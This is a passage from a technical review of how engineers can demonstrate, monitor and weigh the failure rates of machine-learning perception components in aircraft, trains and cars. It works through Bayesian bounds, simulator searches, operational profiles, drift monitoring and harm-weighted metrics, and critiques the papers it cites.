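Littlewood and Strigini's credit of failure-free hours requires a complete prior distribution, which few engineers could defend in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only one belief, for example that they are 80% confident the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

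Suppose the limit is p, which is higher than ε, and the component passes n demands without failing. The least favourable distribution puts the whole 80% exactly at ε, where a clean test supports the component least. It puts the other 20% just above p, where the component breaks the limit but is hardest to catch. Writing θ for the prior confidence, Bayes' rule gives

confidence that the rate is within p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

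For the sign detector, p is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If engineers have a prior belief about a rate ten times lower, the number of failure-free signs they need for 95% confidence depends on how strong that belief is:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Signs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 80% | 8,700 |
| 90% | 4,200 |

A weak belief therefore does not help, since the ordinary test needs 15,000 signs. This comparison is loose, because the ordinary test's 95% describes how often bad components pass, while the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief in this component. A belief about the limit itself is even less useful, because when ε equals p, the powers cancel and the confidence stays at θ however long the test runs.

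The method doesn't make the 10⁻⁹ target practical to demonstrate either. An engineer who starts 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour still needs 1.7 billion failure-free hours.

For conventional software, the prior belief can be that the program has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is better evidence for the absence of faults than for any particular failure rate. Hardly anyone could claim that a neural network that reads camera images has no faults. Its developers would have to defend a belief about a low but nonzero failure rate, and their evidence would mostly be tests of earlier models, which made different mistakes.

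### Searching for failures in a simulator

Random testing wastes most tests on easy cases. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) looked for difficult cases instead. They used images from the flight simulator X-Plane to test a neural network that finds the runway in the view from an aircraft's front camera. They varied the angle of the approach from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway up to 4 nautical miles. An operational model specified how likely each combination was, with most approaches close to 3 degrees. A test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

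The method builds a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts where the network will fail and how uncertain each prediction is. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose three new combinations of angle and distance. One is where the surrogate is most uncertain, one lies on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one comes from inside the predicted failure region. All three choices favour conditions that are likely in service, though this preference fades over time for the first two.
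2. Generate the three images and record whether the network finds the runway.
3. Update the surrogate with the results.

After 333 rounds, Moss and colleagues had run 999 simulations and found 571 failures. Random sampling would have found about six. The 57% is not the network's failure rate, because the search looked for trouble on purpose. To get the failure rate, they laid a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two conditions and added up the operational probabilities of the points where the surrogate predicts a failure:

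estimated failure probability = Σ p(x) × g(x) / Σ p(x),

where p(x) is the operational likelihood of point x, and g(x) is 1 for a predicted failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, and it had settled after just over 400 simulations. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method came within 1% of the true value.

This is impressive for so few runs, but the surrogate assumes that neighbouring conditions give similar results, which random testing does not. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers cannot rely on such continuity in software, because a program may handle every neighbouring case and fail on one odd combination. The assumption is plausible for angle and distance, but the search could still miss a failure region small enough to fit between the 999 points. When the limit is 10⁻⁹, a very small region is enough to push the failure probability above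 it.

The search also covers only two conditions. Moss and colleagues suggest adding others, such as weather, time of day and different runways, but acknowledge that the grid may not scale. With 500 values per condition, a grid over six conditions would have more than 10¹⁶ points. The estimate depends heavily on the operational model, and also on how well the simulator matches reality.

Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for Xwing, the company developing the aircraft, used the method in a full certification argument. They report the same estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³, but after 33 rounds instead of 333 and with different spreads of angles and distances. Changing the operational model would normally change the estimate, so one of the two descriptions may contain a mistake.

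They compare the estimate with a target of 10⁻⁴ per approach, which it exceeds by a factor of 58. But the estimate is the chance of missing the runway in one image at a randomly chosen distance, and an aircraft passes through many distances on each approach. The estimate must therefore be converted from images to approaches before the comparison, much as Pai converts from images to signs.

For a target like this one, engineers could also run random simulations without the surrogate. Under the same operational model, 30,000 simulations without a failure would support a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, and would take about eight hours at one image per second. Guided search is most useful when each simulation takes a lot of time or computing power, or when developers want to know which conditions to fix.

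### A certificate for one in a billion

Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certificate that regulators could use for many kinds of AI. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then tests the system against both, without needing access to its inner workings. In the paper's example, a car's emergency braking system must withstand glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, and the acceptable failure probability is aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

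The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many randomly disturbed copies of one image and records the highest score the network gives any wrong label on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong label would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many images of one category, such as pedestrians, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

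Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not calculate it for their example. At their chosen confidence of 99%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the measured average is exactly zero. A computer that processed a million images per second would need 73,000 years. Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for the braking system and leave a full trial on a real system to future work.

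A tighter inequality would reduce the number of images needed, but assuming a normal curve would remain a problem. On that curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score six standard deviations from the mean, and a practical sample contains no scores that far out. A test of normality mostly checks the middle of the curve. In a sample of a thousand, Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom looks almost normal, yet it produces values beyond six standard deviations about 400 times as often as a normal distribution does. Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which RoMA came within 1% of exact calculations on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. That accuracy is good for a failure rate of a few per cent, but it does not support a claim of one in a billion.

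A simpler objection is that gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original, undisturbed image, that image never enters the calculation. The certificate is therefore a useful measure of how robust correct classifications are to disturbance, but it does not measure the failure rate of the braking system. The framework's separation of the regulator's decision from the developer's test is sensible, but it does not bring a learned component any closer to a proven failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

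### Asking less of the component

If nobody can prove that a component's failure rate is very low, designers can arrange the system so that the rate does not need to be that low. Littlewood and Strigini recommended this in 1993 and cited British nuclear power guidelines, which did not allow a safety case to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that where measurement is possible, teams that only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

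The effect on the amount of evidence is dramatic:

| Limit | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% of demands (the safe.trAIn project) | 300 demands |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign (Pai) | 15,000 signs |
| 10⁻⁴ per approach (Durand and colleagues) | 30,000 approaches |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (Gleirscher and colleagues) | 30 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (catastrophic failure in aviation) | 3 billion hours |

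In what they call a notional analysis, Durand and colleagues classify the runway detector's failure to detect the runway as a major condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach, because other instruments also guide the aircraft and conventional software checks the network's output. Xwing's cargo airline was flying more than 400 flights a week. At 400 a week, with one approach recorded per flight, the airline would take about a year and a half to collect the 30,000 approaches needed for that limit. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per approach, it would need more than 140,000 years.

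Engineers can also make the limit easier to meet by using the component less. Durand and colleagues suggest turning on the runway detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better. This is a legitimate way to meet the limit, provided the aircraft doesn't need the detector before then.

A modest target for the component does not change the target for the aircraft. If at most one approach in a billion may end in catastrophe and the network fails on one in 10,000, engineers also need evidence that the other protections fail on at most one in 100,000 of the approaches where the network has failed.

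## Does a probability measured on a dataset hold in service?

A test result is an average over the conditions in the test set. Even a very large test gives the failure rate only for that mix of conditions, and the component may meet a different mix in service.

### One model on two lines

Suppose an obstacle detector misses one obstacle in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in rain at dusk. On a line in a dry region, 99% of obstacles appear in clear weather and 1% in rain at dusk. The overall miss rate is

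0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴.

On a wetter line, where the split is 90% to 10%, the same model has a miss rate of

0.90 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.10 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³,

which is more than five times as high.

Software engineers use the term operational profile for how often each condition occurs in service. If condition c accounts for a share w_c of all demands, and the component fails on a fraction e_c of those demands, then

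P(failure) = Σ w_c × e_c, summed over all conditions.

With this formula, engineers can measure error rates on one mix of conditions and apply them to another. A test set split equally between the two kinds of weather would give a raw miss rate of 5 × 10⁻³, which is wrong for both lines. The separate rates for each kind of weather are still correct, and engineers only have to weight them correctly for each line.

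Such a balanced set is often better than a realistic one. A set of 15,000 obstacles in the dry line's proportions would include only 150 in rain at dusk, and the model would have a more than one in five chance of missing none of them. Engineers who then assumed a miss rate of zero in rain at dusk would underestimate the miss rate on the wet line by a factor of 12.

### Who knows the frequencies?

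The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers this problem in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), which mentions meteorological offices and databases shared by aviation organisations as possible sources of data. Meteorological offices record hours of rain, but the weights in the formula are shares of demands, so the assessor also needs to know when obstacles appear. EASA calls obtaining reliable information about these distributions one of the major difficulties in judging whether a dataset is complete, and expects most cases to need extensive expert judgement.

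Errors in the weights cause errors in the estimated miss rate. On the dry line, each extra percentage point of rain at dusk adds about 10⁻⁴ to the miss rate. If the experts can say only that the share of rain at dusk is between 1% and 3%, the miss rate is between 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁴, however well the engineers have measured the model.

Engineers can use standard statistical tests to compare a dataset with the expected distribution of simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. These quantities don't fully describe an image, and EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background. It suggests several methods for images, including a program that estimates how likely a dataset is to come from the intended distribution. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify which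 tools and processes developers should use to meet its objectives.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Weather categories are coarse, so a model may handle most rainy scenes well but fail on a few. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the weighted sum to much smaller sets of inputs to estimate Pai's failure probability for inputs that vary continuously.

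Their main example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the model has to say which of two classes it belongs to. If the classes were red and green signals, reading red as green would be the dangerous mistake, but Dong and colleagues count both kinds. The method has four steps:

1. **Divide the square into cells.** From the distances between data points with different labels, they estimate that cells up to 0.004013 wide should not mix classes. They choose a width of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, and assume that all points in a cell have the same true label.
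2. **Estimate the profile.** They place a smooth bump over each data point and add up the bumps, so that the total is highest where points are dense. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its share of inputs. They assume that the data reflect service conditions.
3. **Estimate the error rate in each cell.** They try random points in the cell and count how often the model's answer differs from the cell's true label. This is a check of robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input leave the answer correct. Labelled data in the cell supply the true label. For a cell without data, they use the answer the model itself gives most often. If a cell contains data from both classes, they set its error rate to 1.
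4. **Combine the cells.** They multiply each cell's error rate by its share of inputs and add up the results. They also combine the uncertainties of the estimates, which they assume to be independent, into an upper bound.

Dong and colleagues report results for this example and two other artificial datasets:

| Dataset | Error on the test set | Average over cells, unweighted | Average weighted by the profile |
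|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the Siemens challenge, weighting raises the estimate by about two thirds because the model makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

The gap between the weighted figures in the last column and the test error is more worrying. If the test points also reflect service conditions, the plain test error estimates the same probability without any cells. Yet the weighted figure is about a quarter of the test error for the Siemens challenge and a tenth for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the low figures to the robustness of these models, but step 3 probably contributes. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method treats that answer as correct and records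 an error rate of zero. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is widest there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a strong assumption where a model fails across a whole region, and suggest paying people to label more inputs. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, engineers should not replace a test error with the lower figure.

The upper bounds also look too tight. For the Siemens challenge, Dong and colleagues report a 97.5% bound of 0.0049, almost the same as the estimate. Their formula and reported variance would give about 0.0088, unless the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations.

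### From a square to a photograph

A 256-by-256-pixel colour image consists of nearly 200,000 numbers, each of which is a dimension, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers (eight in their underwater example) and to reconstruct the image from them. They estimate the profile in this compressed space, turn points from it back into images, and test the classifier on slightly altered versions of a random selection of these images.

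This makes the calculation feasible, but the reconstructed images keep the main features of the objects and blur the background, so the method may miss failures that the background causes. The upper bound also becomes less informative, because it now covers only the uncertainty from testing a limited selection of images, not errors in the estimated profile or in the error rate around each image.

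Dong and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects. Adversarial training, which teaches a model with deliberately altered images, lowered the estimated failure probability. On a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, the same training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, where 1 is perfect. They warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

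They acknowledge unsolved problems, including how to learn a profile with many dimensions from sparse data and how to find the true label of an unlabelled input. They doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. They may be right, but an engineer who works with camera images still has no dependable figure.

### What new weights cannot correct

If a condition is missing from the test data, its error rate is unknown even when its weight is known. Suppose snow accounts for 0.1% of obstacles on the dry line, and nobody has tested the detector in snow. The detector may miss none of those obstacles or all of them, so the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻³. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that some safety-critical data are too expensive or too dangerous to gather, so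 the missing data cannot always be collected. If nobody has listed an event, its weight is also unknown.

A single condition can also cover cases with different miss rates. Suppose that in rain at dusk the detector normally misses 0.1% of obstacles, but misses 9.1% when the headlights of an oncoming train shine into the camera. If headlights appear in a tenth of the test cases, the average miss rate is the 1% used above. On a busier line, where they appear in half of the cases, it would be 4.6%. An engineer who had the weather exactly right would still underestimate the miss rate in rain at dusk by a factor of nearly five, because the description of the conditions omits headlights.

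Simulators can supply conditions that are rare or dangerous, but then the error rate applies to simulated images. Dong and colleagues accept simulation if engineers can justify its realism, cover enough scenarios and check it with some real tests. EASA says the test set should ideally be real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example for flight beyond an aircraft's normal limits. Engineers can check a simulator by recreating conditions they have already measured on the line and comparing the error rates. But agreement in clear weather is only weak evidence that the simulated snow is realistic. Error rates measured on real images can also be misleading, and EASA lists the use of one camera in development and another in operation as a source of bias.

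### Changes after approval

A profile that was correct at approval may not stay correct. Distribution shift occurs when the data in service come to differ from the data used in development. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes feature drift, a change in the frequency of each input (P(X)), from concept drift, a change in the correct answer for a given input (P(Y | X)).

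If a railway starts running trains at night, dark images become more common, which is feature drift. Engineers can account for it by reweighting the error rates if they have already measured how the detector performs in the dark. If the railway decides that deer now count as obstacles, an image of a deer that used to be labelled "clear" needs a different label. This is concept drift, and it changes the error rates themselves, so engineers need newly labelled images and a new test.

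### Can monitoring give a warning in time?

EASA wants manufacturers to decide in advance which data to record in service, and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. Manufacturers can then repeat the initial safety assessment with the recorded data and check whether its assumptions still hold. EASA expects the best techniques for this to emerge from experience. What these techniques measure largely determines whether they can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

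The quickest method is to count how often each condition occurs. Suppose the share of obstacles that appear in rain at dusk rises from 1% to 10%. Among 100 obstacles, engineers would expect about ten in these conditions instead of one. The probability of seeing five or more is about 0.4% under the old profile and 98% under the new one. Engineers can then put the new share into the formula and raise the estimate to 1.1 × 10⁻³, probably before the detector has missed an obstacle. The 100 obstacles need to come from many different days, because a single wet evening would otherwise look like a lasting change in conditions.

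Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance estimate how likely their self-parking car's object detector is to work correctly, and update the estimate from moment to moment. The car feeds its measurements of light, rain, fog and speed into a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each other, which returns the estimate and its uncertainty. Like the counting method, the network can only respond to conditions that somebody chose to include.

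SafeML, a method described in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), measures the statistical distance between incoming data and reference data and uses it to estimate how much performance has fallen. Because it needs no list of conditions, it can reveal a change that nobody foresaw. But the distance is an imperfect measure of danger. A new station roof may alter thousands of images without affecting the detector. A few track workers in unfamiliar clothing hardly alter the distribution, yet the detector may miss them. Inputs alone also cannot reveal concept drift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares methods by how long they take as well as by how well they detect shifts, because vehicles such as drones have little computing power.

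Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the errors themselves. Their method resembles a gambler who starts with one coin and bets before each demand that the error rate is above a limit ε. After t demands, the gambler's wealth is

M = Π (1 + λᵢ × (zᵢ − ε)), multiplied over i = 1 to t,

where zᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. As long as the error rate stays within the limit, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most δ, whatever kind of shift occurs.

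For the dry line, suppose the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ and δ is 0.05, so the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20 coins. With a bet of λ = 4.5, each miss multiplies the wealth by about 5.5, and each correct detection reduces it by 0.09%. If the miss rate is 1.1 × 10⁻³ from the start, the alarm sounds after about 3,700 obstacles on average, of which the detector misses about four. Counting the weather needed only 100 obstacles, but it would not have detected a change unrelated to the weather.

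Whether four misses are acceptable depends on what else prevents an accident. A pilot who sees the no-entry sign can report that no alert came, and nobody is hurt. On a driverless train with no other protection, each miss could cause a collision.

The method also needs the correct answer, or label, after every decision. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that labels are often scarce and costly, and proposes combining a few of them with plentiful unlabelled data. In case studies, this gave more accurate and timely monitoring than existing methods that use only labelled or only unlabelled data. Rare errors would still be hard to find. If people checked 100 random obstacle images a day and the model got 1.1 in 1,000 wrong, they would find an error about once every nine days.

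Engineers can get an earlier warning by tracking smaller errors. When Pai's component confirms a sign, they can check the recording for the fraction of images in which the network missed it. A rise in that fraction from 10% to 20% would be clear after a few hundred approaches, and would warn them that the component may start to miss signs altogether much more often. They would still need another source, such as a map of the airport's signs, to find the signs that the component never confirmed.

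## How is the harm of a wrong output measured?

An error rate counts a missed person and a false alarm equally. For a car's pedestrian detector, Delseny and colleagues class a miss as catastrophic but a false alarm as only major, though it may cause needless abrupt braking. Some misses are also far more harmful than others, so giving every miss the same larger weight in the loss function would not fully account for the harm.

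### The same miss in different situations

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (d − v × t)),

where v is the speed at which the car is closing on the object, d is the distance and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, an object 50 metres away requires moderate braking of 2.5 m/s². At 20 metres it requires an emergency stop of 7.3 m/s². At 10 metres it would require 20 m/s², about twice what a car can manage.

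Trains need much more room. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, considers a train travelling at 130 kilometres per hour towards a car stranded on the track. The train brakes at 1 m/s² and sounds its horn as soon as it detects the car, and the car's driver can hear the horn from 350 metres. His formulas give these results:

| Distance at which the train detects the car | Speed at impact | Time the driver has to get out after hearing the horn |
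|---|---|---|
| More than 652 m | No collision | Not needed |
| 600 m | 37 km/h | 18 seconds |
| 350 m | 88 km/h | 12 seconds |
| 100 m | 120 km/h | 3 seconds |
| Not detected | 130 km/h | None |

The German standard that Tagiew uses assumes that if the train hits the car at more than 40 km/h, a driver still inside dies. A count of misses would treat the first four rows as equal successes, although the driver is safe in the first and probably dead in the fourth.

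Harm also depends on who else can prevent the accident. If Pai's system missed a no-entry sign, the failure would be more serious in an aircraft taxiing without a pilot.

Sometimes a missed detection makes no difference because the accident would happen anyway. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) studied a camera system that detects other aircraft so that the autopilot can avoid them. For each situation, they calculated how much a miss adds to the expected future harm, compared with a detection. The difference is largest when there is just enough time to avoid a collision. It is small when the other aircraft is so close that the two will collide whether or not the camera detects it.

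A detector with fewer misses can therefore be the more dangerous one. Suppose engineers test two pedestrian detectors on 10,000 encounters each, with these invented results:

| Situation | Extra deaths per miss | Misses by detector A | Misses by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far away, with time to detect the person later | 0.001 | 90 | 20 |
| Just enough room to stop | 0.5 | 2 | 12 |
| Too close to stop | 0 | 8 | 8 |
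| **Total misses** | | **100** | **40** |
| **Expected extra deaths** | | **1.1** | **6.0** |

Detector B misses fewer than half as many people as detector A, but its misses cause more than five times as many deaths.

### Varshney's definition of safety

An ordinary loss L(f(X), Y) compares only the model's output with the truth. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, points out that the human cost of an error may also depend on the input X. The loss then becomes a harm function, L(X, f(X), Y), which gives the cost of an output from the situation, the output and the truth. Its average over everything the model will encounter is the expected harm:

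expected harm = E[L(X, f(X), Y)].

This is 1.1 deaths per 10,000 encounters for detector A and 6.0 for detector B. In practice, the situation has to include more than the model's input, since an image of the road doesn't show whether the brakes are worn.

Varshney counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. A badly compressed video, for example, is too minor to be a safety problem. He defines safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the epistemic uncertainty about them. Risk is the expected cost of harm. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information could in principle reduce it.

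The second part of the definition matters when two models have the same expected harm. Suppose one detector missed one person in 1,000 in a large test in snow. Nobody has tested a second detector in snow, but its engineers guess that it would do equally well. Their expected harm is the same, but the second is less safe by Varshney's definition.

Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists would express all uncertainty as probability and so reject the distinction. A more practical difficulty is that he doesn't say how to weigh expected harm against uncertainty, so his definition doesn't determine whether a thoroughly tested detector is safer than a barely tested one with a lower estimate of expected harm. Delseny and colleagues avoid this difficulty by describing a safe model as one that minimises expected harm, but their description leaves out the uncertainty.

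### How railways add up injuries

A harm function needs a common unit for different injuries, and railways already have one. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009) measures the consequences of accidents in "fatalities and weighted serious injuries", where one serious injury counts as 0.1 deaths. Officials divide the total by the distance trains travel and compare the result with a reference value for each country.

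Britain has used a longer scale. In the Office of Rail and Road's *Rail Safety Statistics* (2015), one death equals 10 major injuries, 200 minor injuries that the operator must report by law, or 1,000 minor injuries that it need not report. A thousand bruises therefore count as much as a death on this scale, but they count for nothing in Varshney's approach if bruises fall below his threshold.

Both scales were designed for monitoring whole railways, where one very severe accident can dominate several years of figures. The European Commission's method allows for this. If a country's average is more than 20% above its reference value, officials check whether the worst recent accident was more severe than any in the data behind the reference value. If it was, they remove it and recalculate the average.

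This is a reasonable way to find out whether a railway is getting steadily worse, and a later step checks whether accidents have become more frequent. But a few years of weighted injuries are very weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

### An average that hides a catastrophe

Aviation's severity table doesn't add different harms together, so it can favour a different design from the one with the lowest expected harm.

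Imagine two automatic braking systems for airliners. System A brakes needlessly 8 × 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour, and each time 20 passengers suffer minor injuries. System B never brakes needlessly, but 5 × 10⁻⁹ times per flight hour it fails in a way that kills 100 people. If 200 minor injuries equal one death, as on the British scale, the expected harm per flight hour is

System A: 8 × 10⁻⁶ × 20/200 = 8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths,

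System B: 5 × 10⁻⁹ × 100 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths.

System B has the lower expected harm, but its failure is catastrophic and its probability is five times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹. System A's needless braking is a major failure condition and stays within the limit of 10⁻⁵, so only System A is acceptable under the table.

In a fleet that flies 90 million hours, System A would cause about 720 needless stops and 14,400 minor injuries, but no deaths. System B would have a 36% chance of at least one accident that kills 100 people. Its expected number of deaths is 45, but the actual number can only be zero or a multiple of 100. Varshney similarly points out that the average harm over a limited number of uses may be much higher than the expected value.

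One alternative, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes. Corso and colleagues use it to make their estimates more cautious. In this example, it helps only if the engineers average over a small enough fraction of the worst flight hours. Over the worst 1%, System B still has the lower average harm, at 5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour against 8 × 10⁻⁵ for System A. Over the worst millionth, System B averages 0.5 deaths per hour and System A only 0.1. To choose the right fraction, engineers would already need a good idea of how rare the catastrophe is.

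The severity table has weaknesses too. It puts accidents that kill 100 people and 500 people in the same class, with the same limit. It also treats each failure condition separately, so it doesn't show their combined harm. Delseny and colleagues note that expected harm differs from aviation's definition of risk, and suggest linking the harm function to severity. A simple way to do this would be to reject every design that breaks a limit in the table, then choose the remaining design with the lowest expected harm.

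### Training a model to avoid harmful errors

Delseny and colleagues suggest putting the harm function into the loss, so that training reduces harm directly. The main effect is often to make the model more cautious. If a miss costs c times as much as a false alarm, and correct answers cost nothing, the cheapest policy is to brake whenever

P(person) > 1 / (1 + c).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the system should brake when a person is more likely than not to be present. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, it should brake when the probability exceeds about 1%. The lower threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms, even if the model is no better at telling people from shadows. Setting the threshold this way requires calibrated probabilities.

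Corso and colleagues tested what else training can achieve. They simulated 1,000 encounters between aircraft, all of which would lead to a near-collision if neither aircraft took avoiding action. They then compared detectors trained in four ways:

| Training method | Near-collisions compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss and images | Baseline |
| Loss that includes the risk of a miss | Slightly fewer |
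| More images of situations where a miss matters most | 33% fewer |
| Both changes | 37% fewer |

For the aircraft detector, the new images helped much more than the new loss. But on a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, the new loss alone increased the average time before failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. One likely reason for the difference is that the pendulum model estimates an angle, so it can learn to err in the safer direction, while a detector that misses an intruding aircraft has no safer way to miss it.

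Corso and colleagues could generate as many dangerous encounters as they wanted in a simulator. Engineers who rely on real recordings may have very few, and weighting them more heavily doesn't add information. Suppose only ten of a million training images show a person in front of a low sun, and engineers give each of those ten a weight of 10,000. The ten images then make up about 9% of the total weight, but the model may just memorise them.

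The weighting also makes the average loss less reliable. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample gives

(Σw)² / Σw² ≈ 1,200.

The weighted average is therefore about as noisy as an ordinary average over 1,200 images, although the set contains a million.

A lower weighted loss isn't evidence that a model meets a safety target either. Suppose the loss is 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. One model misses a person in 0.01% of images and raises a false alarm in 2%, so its average loss is 0.03. After retraining, it misses a person in 0.02% of images and raises a false alarm in 0.2%. Its average loss falls by about a quarter, to 0.022, even though it misses twice as many people. If the target limits misses, engineers have to count them separately. Corso and colleagues also warn that their methods do not guarantee safety and that the resulting systems need further testing.

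### Scoring detectors by the danger of their errors

Developers usually compare detectors by average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. Missing a car straight ahead lowers the score as much as missing one in a distant parking space. Researchers have proposed several scores that give dangerous errors more weight.

In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) score a detector on whether it places the near side of an object at least as close as it really is. If the detector places a lorry further away than it is, the car may brake too late. In their earlier simulations, a combination of this score and a standard one had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision.

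They also trained SparseDrive, a model that detects objects and plans a car's path, with a new loss that gave more weight to the parts of each object nearest the car. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. A standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the version that collided more often.

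Neither collision rate says how often a car would crash per hour on real roads. Liao and colleagues attempt a conversion to real accidents for a different system, in which roadside sensors help cars to see around an intersection. They estimate that a gain of 7.5 points on a safety-weighted score would reduce collisions at the intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. Their calculation is

reduction = 0.8 × (√5.48 / 5) × 7.5 ≈ 2.81,

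where 0.8 is the assumed strength of the correlation between score and collisions, and 5 is the typical spread of scores between detectors.

The square root represents the random variation in the number of collisions from year to year, but the formula needs the variation in collisions between better and worse detectors. The estimated benefit therefore depends on the period chosen. It is 51% over one year, 26% over four years and more than 100% over three months. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis relies on strong assumptions and call it an initial estimate.

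Kaul and colleagues score a miss by the hardest braking it would have required at any moment, and a false detection by the speed the car would lose by braking for it. A false detection that persists for many images therefore counts more. Between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined fell below their thresholds for critical errors.

On a public collection of driving recordings called nuScenes, they compared three systems that detect and track cars:

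| System | False cars | Total speed lost to false cars (m/s) | Critical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 696 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 764 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 919 |

AB3DMOT made fewer false car detections than CenterPoint but would have caused about 50% more needless braking. BEVFusion was by far the best on false car detections but the worst on critical misses.

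Kaul and colleagues deliberately use a broad test of whether two vehicles could collide, which ignores lanes and road boundaries, so these figures are not accident counts. About 90% of the critical misses of cars on nuScenes involved vehicles outside the car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding errors worth investigating, but not for safety certification.

### Who decides how bad each error is?

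Any single measure of harm depends on how it weights different outcomes, and data alone can't settle those weights. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that the severity of an outcome depends on whose perspective the loss represents. They also doubt that anyone could list every outcome of a machine such as a self-driving car, let alone ask people how bad each one would be, so they suggest estimating severity from data instead. Accident records could show how often a certain kind of collision kills someone, but people would still have to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

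Public attitudes don't provide a consistent measure of harm either. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that society tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft. A harm function that weighted all deaths equally would not reproduce this difference.

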